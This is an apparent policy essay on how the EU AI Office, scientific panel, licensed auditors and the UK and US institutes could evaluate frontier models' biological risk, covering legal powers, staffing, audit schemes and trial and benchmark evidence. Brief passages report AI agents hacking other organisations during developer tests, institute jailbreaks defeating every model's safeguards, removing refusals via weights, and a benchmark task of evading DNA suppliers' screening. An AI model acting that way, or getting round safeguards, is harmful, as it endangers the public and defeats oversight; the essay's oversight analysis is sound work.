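The AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check whether a provider complies with the AI Act, if the information it has requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only models with systemic risk.

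Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons. The AI Office asks for the test logs and receives only a summary. The office could then evaluate the model to check compliance. If an independent study had found that the model gave novices dangerous help, the office could investigate the risk without asking for documents first.

An investigation may also begin with a warning, called a "qualified alert", from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, at least 31, to support the alert. The AI Office has two weeks to process it and may close it without acting.

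Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto under Article 92. The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before the Commission formally requests access to the model. The Commission must state in the request its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. A company that denies access faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

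The AI Office's staff can do the testing themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. If the results are bad, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the provider to reduce the risk and, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also make a provider's commitments legally binding.

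The law is less clear about models that are not yet on the market. The Act generally exempts testing before release, which put a hacking incident during OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 in a "murky area", according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The same doubt could arise if the Commission demanded an unreleased model for a biological evaluation. Waiting until release would be a particular problem with open models, because the Commission can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

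The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds preliminary evidence that a provider has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health. But it may have to get that evidence from the developer.

### What the Commission can ask to see

The emergency power comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which also sets out the kinds of access the Commission can demand for an evaluation. These include the model's source code and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The Commission can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, or to use the computers that host it. It can also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

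Access to the weights would let evaluators train the model further, either to remove its refusals or to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. If a model refused as many tasks as GPT-5.5 did in SecureBio's protein-design test, the Commission could demand any version the developer had that lacked trained refusals, or use the weights to make one itself.

The Commission can also set technical requirements, such as the model's speed and how much work it can handle at once. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 50 agent tasks 20 times each, and each run takes two hours, for a total of 2,000 hours. If the developer allows only five runs at a time, the test takes 400 hours, or almost 17 days. With 50 at a time, it takes 40 hours. A developer could therefore obstruct an evaluation without formally refusing access. The regulation prohibits constraints that materially impede the work.

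The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer's servers would store the evaluators' dangerous biology questions. The Code of Practice also protects evaluators' questions, but it is voluntary.

These powers go well beyond the access developers have usually given outside testers. They are useful only if the Commission has people who know how to work with a model's weights and can recognise a dangerous answer.

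### How the Commission appoints independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts in three ways. It can publish a call for applications, and may keep a list of suitable candidates to appoint later without a new selection. It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel. Or it can buy the service through public procurement.

A standing list would be most practical for biological evaluations, because the Commission could check candidates' qualifications and security before it needed their help. Appointing panel members may be even quicker, but the Commission could choose from only 60 people. Procurement takes longer but lets the Commission specify a whole team and its equipment.

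The Commission must consider an expert's independence whichever route it uses. It looks at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and at contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because an expert who relies on the Commission for work has a reason to please it.

Suppose the Belgian laboratory finishes testing a model for one developer in March 2027, and in January 2028 the Commission wants it to evaluate a rival's model. The contract ended ten months earlier, so the Commission must take it into account. This wouldn't automatically exclude the laboratory, but the Commission would have to explain why a company recently paid by one developer could fairly judge another. The laboratory might have to choose between private clients and public appointments.

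### Whether a virologist qualifies

Suppose the Commission wants to appoint a virologist who has worked at the bench for 20 years but has never studied AI. She could judge whether a model's advice would work in practice. But Article 92, read literally, rules her out, because it requires independent experts to meet the criteria for the scientific panel, which include "scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*).

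The Commission has interpreted the criterion more broadly for the panel itself. Regulation 2025/454 also accepts expertise in the impacts of AI, or expertise otherwise relevant to enforcing the Act, including knowledge of "applied sectors". The virologist could argue that she fits this description. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) is stricter. It accepts expertise in CBRN risks involving general-purpose AI, but also requires proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. A virologist would therefore qualify if she had published a study of how language models help novices, but not if she had published only on viruses.

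A court may reject the generous interpretation, because an implementing regulation can't override the Act. Under Regulation 2026/1755, a developer can object that an expert doesn't meet the criteria. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. Few objections will meet that standard, especially as the Commission judges them itself. But if the Commission later fined the developer based on the virologist's findings, the developer could raise the same objection in the EU courts.

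A mixed team would solve the problem only if the Commission appointed it as an organisation. If the Commission appointed an engineer, a statistician and the virologist separately, each would be an independent expert and would have to know about AI. Regulation 2026/1755 appears to allow the appointment of an organisation, since it refers to an expert's ownership, governance and personnel. The organisation would then be the expert, and could rely on its engineers for the expertise in AI and have the virologist grade the answers.

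Procurement is a natural way to hire such an organisation, but it doesn't change the criteria. The Commission could avoid the issue by having the AI Office run the evaluation with the virologist as a paid adviser. A developer might still complain if the virologist's judgement decided the outcome, because she would then be doing an independent expert's work without having been appointed as one.

The rule therefore makes it hard to appoint the virologist alone, but the Commission can still use her knowledge. A more serious fault is that the rule requires expertise in AI but not in biology. Under Article 92, the Commission could appoint five AI engineers and no biologist to assess biological risk. Article 31 has the same gap for notified bodies. Legislators could correct Article 92 by requiring the team as a whole to have expertise in both AI and the risk it is assessing. Until they do, the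 Commission could write this requirement into its calls and tenders.

### Biologists on the scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as experienced in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. Biology isn't on this list, though the Commission's page about the panel includes misuse risks among the members' areas of expertise.

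At least two members specialise in biosecurity. Cassidy Nelson, a physician, has led biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Jassi Pannu, also a physician, works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna applies AI to biomedicine. Many other members work on machine learning, AI safety or law.

Nelson and Pannu could help write harm scenarios or judge whether a developer's threshold makes sense, but two people can't carry out a full biological assessment, and the panel may need them for other tasks. If the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model, it must check whether this would compromise a panel task the member is already working on. If it would, someone else has to take over that task, and few people on the panel could do so for a task on biology.

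The panel is better suited to warning of risks. Its members are not allowed to work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they can prepare an alert on their own initiative. But they can see a developer's confidential test results only if 20 members support a request and the AI Office approves it.

### Staff and outside help

The AI Office's AI safety unit, which supervises providers of models with systemic risk, has about 35 to 40 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 in July, tportal reported 37, and Virkkunen told Müller there were more than 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people were joining the AI Office, but these may be the unit's existing staff, because the *New York Times* still put the unit at about 40 people in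 late September.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice reportedly wanted 100 staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and that the work will probably take more than 150. These figures are judgements about workload, and the groups making them generally favour strict supervision. But if the unit divided 36 people equally among the Code's four risks, only nine would work on CBRN, including lawyers and managers.

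Virkkunen says most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They could probably build a secure test environment and read an agent's logs, but they would need help judging whether the agent's laboratory advice was sound. tportal reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who has led it since January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent much of his career on telecommunications policy.

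The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the unit has still recruited some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

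For biology, the AI Office mainly relies on a consortium led by FAR.AI. The consortium won its contract through a €9.08 million tender, which The EU AI Act Newsletter links to the AI Office's powers under Articles 89, 92 and 93. The work includes risk-modelling workshops, evaluation tools, a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and ongoing monitoring. The consortium will also assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

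The advertised value of the CBRN contract was €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Over three years that is €600,000 a year, which has to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as well. If the consortium ran a laboratory trial as large as the one on mid-2025 models, with almost 24,000 hours of participants' time, and paid €20 an hour, this pay alone would come to about

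24,000 × €20 = €480,000,

or 80% of a year's budget, before it paid for a laboratory or supervisors. The contract may be enough for question sets and agent tasks, but hardly for regular laboratory trials.

The consortium's members also have ties that matter under the independence test. If the Commission wanted to appoint SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would have to consider any contract under which SecureBio tested OpenAI's models in 2026. The Commission could instead have its own staff or another organisation run SecureBio's tests. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, so the AI Office also has to make sure he doesn't advise it on FAR.AI's work.

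### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with formal requests for information, which it sent in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered the largest companies' use of external evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. The answers could show whether the companies have had outsiders check their biological assessments.

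The Commission's public tone hardened after AI agents hacked other organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some of the incidents from the press.

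OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November. The Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission itself said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

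A slow start is reasonable for a new regulator, and information requests are the normal first step. But the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about hacking, and a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October dealt with loss of control, monitoring models and AI that improves itself. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the Commission against spending all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. The unit has few technical staff, so the time they spend on hacking leaves less for preparing a biological evaluation.

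Formal investigations could also worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American technology companies. The Commission would face the same pressure if it tried to restrict an American model because of biological risk, and the scientific evidence would probably be harder to explain than evidence that a server was hacked.

### The British and American institutes

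The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities, including biological ones, and publishes some of the results. But it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The government said at the launch that the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any AI system "safe".

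In May 2024, the institute reported that several models had answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. It identified the models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which companies had made them. In December 2025, it reported that people without specialist training in a virology planning study were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan with a model's help as with the internet alone, though writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

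The institute also tests safeguards, and it found ways round the protections of every system it examined. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. In 2025 the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses. OpenAI had given the testers versions with some safeguards switched off. A public institute can therefore get deep access without legal powers if its testers are useful to the developer.

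Voluntary access is less reliable when the developer sees less benefit in it or is in a hurry. Google DeepMind told *Time* in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model. The institute had no power to fine the company, though it could ask for earlier access next time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency. The government set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Its remit includes biosecurity, but it has had much less money than its British counterpart. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, while the British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million.

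CAISI also relies on agreements with developers. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Late that year, it and the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their biological abilities. SecureBio says CAISI has since hired it to develop biological evaluations. CAISI can test open models without an agreement, and in 2025 it examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly for performance and security.

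The three institutions could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. The EU, the UK and the United States belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for measuring and evaluating AI. The British institute could help the AI Office choose biological tests and train people to run them. Sharing results about a particular model would be harder, because the institute gets its access through agreements with developers. A developer might stop cooperating if it expected its results to reach a regulator that could fine it, so the AI Office would still have to do its own testing.

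## The case for licensed auditors who examine the developer

Public authorities have too few staff to test every frontier model thoroughly, and developers already test their own models for biological risk. An auditor would start from that work by reading the test records, interviewing staff and checking whether the developer's claims are true. It would test the model itself only where the records left doubt.

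Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, to promote such audits. When it launched in January 2026, Fortune (2026) said its idea was that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to "grade their own homework".

### An audit opinion, a test result and a certificate

Suppose a developer announces that it gave its new model three biology tests before release and found that the model didn't significantly help novices. If the Belgian laboratory tested the model, it would produce a measurement, such as a score of 52% on a set of virology questions. If a notified body had power over models, its certificate would mean that the model met the legal requirements and could go on sale. An auditor would give an opinion on the announcement, and might confirm that the developer ran all three tests on the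 version it released, reported any bad results and followed its own published rule for releasing models.

Financial audits work the same way. The auditor tells investors whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances, so a company can get a clean opinion in a year when it loses a lot of money. A developer could likewise get a clean opinion for accurately reporting that its model is dangerous.

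Audits can uncover things that tests miss. An auditor who read the invoices of PIP, the breast implant maker, might have noticed that it was buying the wrong silicone. A developer could hide an alarming result more easily from an outside tester than from an auditor who reads the logs and talks to the staff. Biological risk also depends on things no test of the model can measure, such as how well the developer protects the weights from theft and which customers get weaker safeguards.

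### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with co-authors at dozens of organisations, defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs secure access to non-public information for both. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors can be more confident in their conclusions at higher levels.

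An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one AI system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model under different settings, and sees some internal information about the system and the decisions behind it. The auditor could rerun a few biology tests and conclude that the published scores are credible, but could conclude little about how the company treats its other models.

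AAL-2 gives moderate assurance, takes at least several months and also covers the company's general practices. The auditor gets partial access to the inner workings of the main systems and can remove all their safeguards. It sees the unredacted safety cases (the developer's written arguments that its models are safe enough), information on past incidents, and samples of the training and testing logs. It can also interview staff in several departments. The auditor could then judge whether the company follows its biological testing procedure even when a release is running late.

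AAL-3 and AAL-4 require deeper and more continuous scrutiny. At AAL-4, the auditor's conclusion should hold even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This is more practical than certifying every model, because an audit that takes a few weeks fits between releases three months apart, and a company-wide audit doesn't have to delay any particular release.

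But a high level of assurance doesn't mean the model is safe. At AAL-4, an auditor could be almost certain that a developer ran a weak biology test exactly as it described. Evaluating the developer against relevant standards ought to prevent this, but experts haven't yet agreed on a standard for biological tests.

### What the American states have enacted

Several American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The table compares the main ones with the voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September.

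| Measure | Who may be an auditor | Who approves auditors | Must auditors know biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Any person, partnership or corporation that registers | Nobody; the state keeps a register | Not by name, but the team needs any specialist expertise the audit calls for |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors that apply for designation, including universities and non-profits | The state's Government Operations Agency | Not by name; the agency must consider their "technical expertise" |
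| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent third party that the developer hires | The bill's summary mentions no approval | The bill's summary mentions no such requirement |
| Virginia's study | Undecided | Possibly a state licensing agency | The study's terms don't mention it |
| White House accord | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Nobody; each company makes its own choice | No |

California enacted both of its laws on 9 September. AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits from 1 January 2029. To register, an auditor submits its operating procedure, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration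 is not an endorsement.

The auditor must make sure that its team has "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope of the audit". If the audit covers a developer's biological tests, the team should include a biologist. But the law provides for the state to investigate after someone reports a violation, so an unqualified team could work for years before anyone checked. Licensed accountants are exempt from this requirement if they follow their own profession's rules, which also require competence, so California's Board of Accountancy could have to investigate whether an accounting firm should have hired a microbiologist.

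The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its witness, Laura Bennett, argued that there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its objection is a good one for biology. The bill requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

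SB 813 is more selective. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), so an official with good scientific advice could notice that an applicant's biology benchmark is out of date. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't have to invite biologists. Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation.

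The 2025 draft of SB 813 was closer to product certification. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and each body would have had to explain its approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a developer was sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed the certificate, the presumption and the mention of biological threats. They also changed the definition of a covered audit from a check on whether a model met minimum safety requirements to an examination of the developer's internal controls. An audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

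Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and made it the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of that revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must also publish redacted audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The embarrassment of a bad report may deter violations more than the fine does.

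The audit will probably cover biology. Each large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Illinois largely copied California's 2025 transparency law, which counts expert-level help with biological weapons among those risks. But the developer writes the framework. If the developer commits only to a multiple-choice quiz, the auditor may have to accept the quiz as compliance. An annual audit would also examine many models after customers had begun using them.

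As first written, a Virginia bill would have had the state's information technology agency license verification organisations with the help of an AI safety board, according to VPAP (2026), a website that tracks Virginia politics. Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the House version, said he turned it into a study because an order by President Trump put $1.48 billion of the state's broadband funding at risk (Radio IQ, *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026). The enacted text gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for these organisations, and possibly a licence, would be workable (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission also had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, which is a particularly hard question for biology.

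Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, describes a model in which the state sets safety goals and approved organisations compete to check whether products meet them. Companies volunteer, and those that pass get a seal of approval, which would be closer to a certificate than to an audit opinion. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme of this kind in May 2026. Because the verifiers would write the technical criteria, private organisations could decide how much help with biology a frontier model can give and still pass.

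### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties. Each company promises to monitor its models in areas that include biosecurity, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a board committee receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

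Under the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outsider is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A filter that blocks every question on the company's list of dangerous topics is operating as intended, even if a virologist would have written a different list. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also means that one company could hire an accounting firm to check its paperwork, while another could hire SecureBio to try to get round its safeguards.

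The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised could see more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they could watch the company make decisions instead of reconstructing them from records. This would provide some of what AAL-2 requires, namely continuous monitoring and staff interviews. But critics of OpenAI's first agreements say they fall short of this. None of the reported tasks concerns biology. An embedded biologist could question the company's choice of test before the result was known, when a poor choice would still be easy to correct.

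### Whether an auditor needs biologists

Suppose a developer has promised to add stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 70% on a 200-question biology quiz. Its new model gets 128 answers right, or 64%. An auditor without biologists checks the logs, finds that the developer used the right version and counted every answer, and gives a clean opinion.

A microbiologist then reads the quiz and finds that the answer key is wrong for 40 questions. The model had matched the faulty key on four of these, so on the other 160 questions it got 124 right:

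124 / 160 = 77.5%

The model should have had the stronger safeguards. The microbiologist might add that even a perfect quiz would be the wrong test for a claim about novices, because a quiz can't show whether a model can teach laboratory technique. The auditor confirmed that the developer had run the test as described, but couldn't have known it was a bad test.

An auditor without biologists could still discover that the developer had dropped unwelcome results, raised the threshold after seeing the score, or given its safety team only an afternoon to read the report. But it would need a biologist to interpret some findings. It could confirm when Anthropic last added an automated biology test, for example, but could not judge whether the existing tests were still hard enough.

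Supporters can reply that auditors routinely hire specialists. An accounting firm that audits a mining company may pay a geologist to check how much ore is in the ground. SB 813 allows verification organisations to engage outside experts instead of employing them. International auditing standards also permit the use of outside specialists, but the auditor must assess the specialist's competence and objectivity and understand the field well enough to judge the work. The auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion. The AI Act similarly requires notified bodies to be able to evaluate their subcontractors' work.

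If an accounting firm hired the Belgian laboratory, it should ask whether the developer's tests would have revealed it if the model could give novices dangerous help. If the firm asked only whether the quiz's answers are correct, the laboratory would fix the 40 errors and might never mention that a quiz is the wrong test. The firm would then have to get the laboratory access to the questions, the logs and, if necessary, a version of the model without safeguards, and make sure that the laboratory hadn't written any of the tests itself.

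The developer's biologists will probably defend their tests, and the audit firm has to decide who is right. An accountant can check that each side has answered the other's points, but can't tell whether a virologist's objection is serious or pedantic. The firm therefore needs at least one experienced biologist on staff with the authority to withhold a clean opinion.

A regulator could require this biologist to sign the part of the opinion on biological tests. AB 1405 already requires an audit report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. A firm without a biologist should therefore have to report that nobody judged whether the tests were suitable, unless it and the developer had agreed to exclude that question from the scope.

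## Whether present tests can support a verdict on biological risk

The biologist who signs an audit opinion has to decide whether the developer ran a suitable test, as would a notified body, the AI Office or an outside evaluator. They all need a test that separates models with acceptable biological risk from models with unacceptable risk, and no existing test does this reliably. Laboratory trials with volunteers come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know.

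### The laboratory trial

The largest study of this kind is the trial of 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Its main outcome was whether participants completed three of the five tasks, which together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The group with AI models had 77 members, and the group with only the internet had 76. Four people in the first group and five in the second completed all three tasks:

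4 / 77 = 5.2% and 5 / 76 = 6.6%

One fewer person finished in the group with models than in the other group. If two more of its members had finished, it would have come out ahead, with a success rate of 7.8%. Even if ten had finished instead of four, which would have made its success rate about twice the other group's, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it.

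Most of the other results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that people with models would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind as people with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 could do it with a model, but the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 52.

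The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does little to show that they added nothing, and it provides little information about the models of 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case, partly because people will get better at using models and developers will connect the models to better tools.

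### How large a decisive trial would have to be

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

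To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the usual significance level, a new trial would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320

people in each group. If the researchers tested only for an increase and ignored the possibility that models make people worse, about 250 would be enough. With 320 per group and the same timetable, participants would spend almost 100,000 hours in the laboratory. At €20 an hour their pay would come to about €2 million, more than the advertised value of the AI Office's entire three-year contract on CBRN risks.

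A certifier would need an even larger trial, because it would want to show that a model does *not* double the success rate. Suppose the model really makes no difference and 6.6% of both groups succeed. For an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below a ratio of 2, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (0.934 / 0.066) / (ln 2)² ≈ 460

people. Choosing easier tasks would help a lot. If 20% of novices could complete the tasks unaided, the same formula gives about 130 people per group. But the easier the tasks are, the less they resemble the work an attacker would have to do.

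### What the written tests show

The models look far more dangerous on written tests. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which has questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. For each question, the test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list, often using an image. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the leading model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

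Models have since moved further ahead of the experts, who averaged 22% on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored 59% and 55%.

Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs the test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable when all three models score so far above the experts. But if a law had set the limit at 57%, Mythos 5 would have exceeded it on the new software and Opus 5 on the old.

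SecureBio combines several tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. The index is good for following this trend but less suited to supporting a verdict, because two models can reach the same score in different ways, one by troubleshooting experiments and the other by writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio also expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually rather than at a single clear threshold.

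In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested an unnamed open-source model on the 1,010 prompts of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They had chosen prompts that are hard to answer with an ordinary web search. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated the model's answers, and the team converted the ratings into letter grades, where an A means that few answers are worrying.

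The model got an F for accuracy because 88% of its answers were above the stricter of the team's two limits. It got an A when the team counted only answers that were accurate, complete and hazardous to the public, which made up 10% of the total. It got a C when the team counted answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete, which made up 48%. Its overall grade was B+.

The C is also doubtful. In the paper's breakdown by subject, this last measure ranges from 76% to 94% across the nine categories, so it can't average 48%, and every category gets an F. The pilot shows that a team of experts can grade a thousand long answers in an orderly way, but also that the grade depends heavily on the rule chosen for combining the ratings.

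### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

The written tests measure what a model knows when an expert asks the question, whereas novices in the trial had to work out what to ask. A virologist who writes a troubleshooting question includes only the details that matter, while a novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Novices also struggle to recognise a bad answer. When participants needed exact genetic sequences and materials, the models often got them wrong, and the group with access to models requested the correct materials no more often than the other group.

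Some laboratory skills are also hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show what to do with one's hands. By the eighth week, participants with access to models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without access had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

A long procedure can also make a model's real help harder to detect. Suppose 55 in 100 novices pass the first stage without a model and 69 in 100 pass it with one, but in both groups only 12% of those who pass can complete the second. The number who finish then rises from 6.6 to 8.3 in 100. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss that difference, even though the model clearly helped with the first stage.

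Results from computer-only work fit this explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the effect is too large to dismiss. Models seem to help novices a great deal with answering questions and, in 2025 at least, much less with carrying out the experiments.

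*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, draws a similar lesson from the laboratory trial and calls for rigorous validation in real laboratories.

### Agents and laboratory robots

Agents that use biological software may narrow the gap between answering questions and doing experiments. *ABC-Bench* compared eight models with biologists who had at least two years of programming experience. The tasks were to design pieces of DNA, get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks, and write instructions for a laboratory robot. The experts had up to five hours for each task and scored between 20% and 33% on average. Every model that did not refuse the tasks beat the median expert.

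Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and some of their mistakes were programming errors, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The models also did worst on the task that had no published method.

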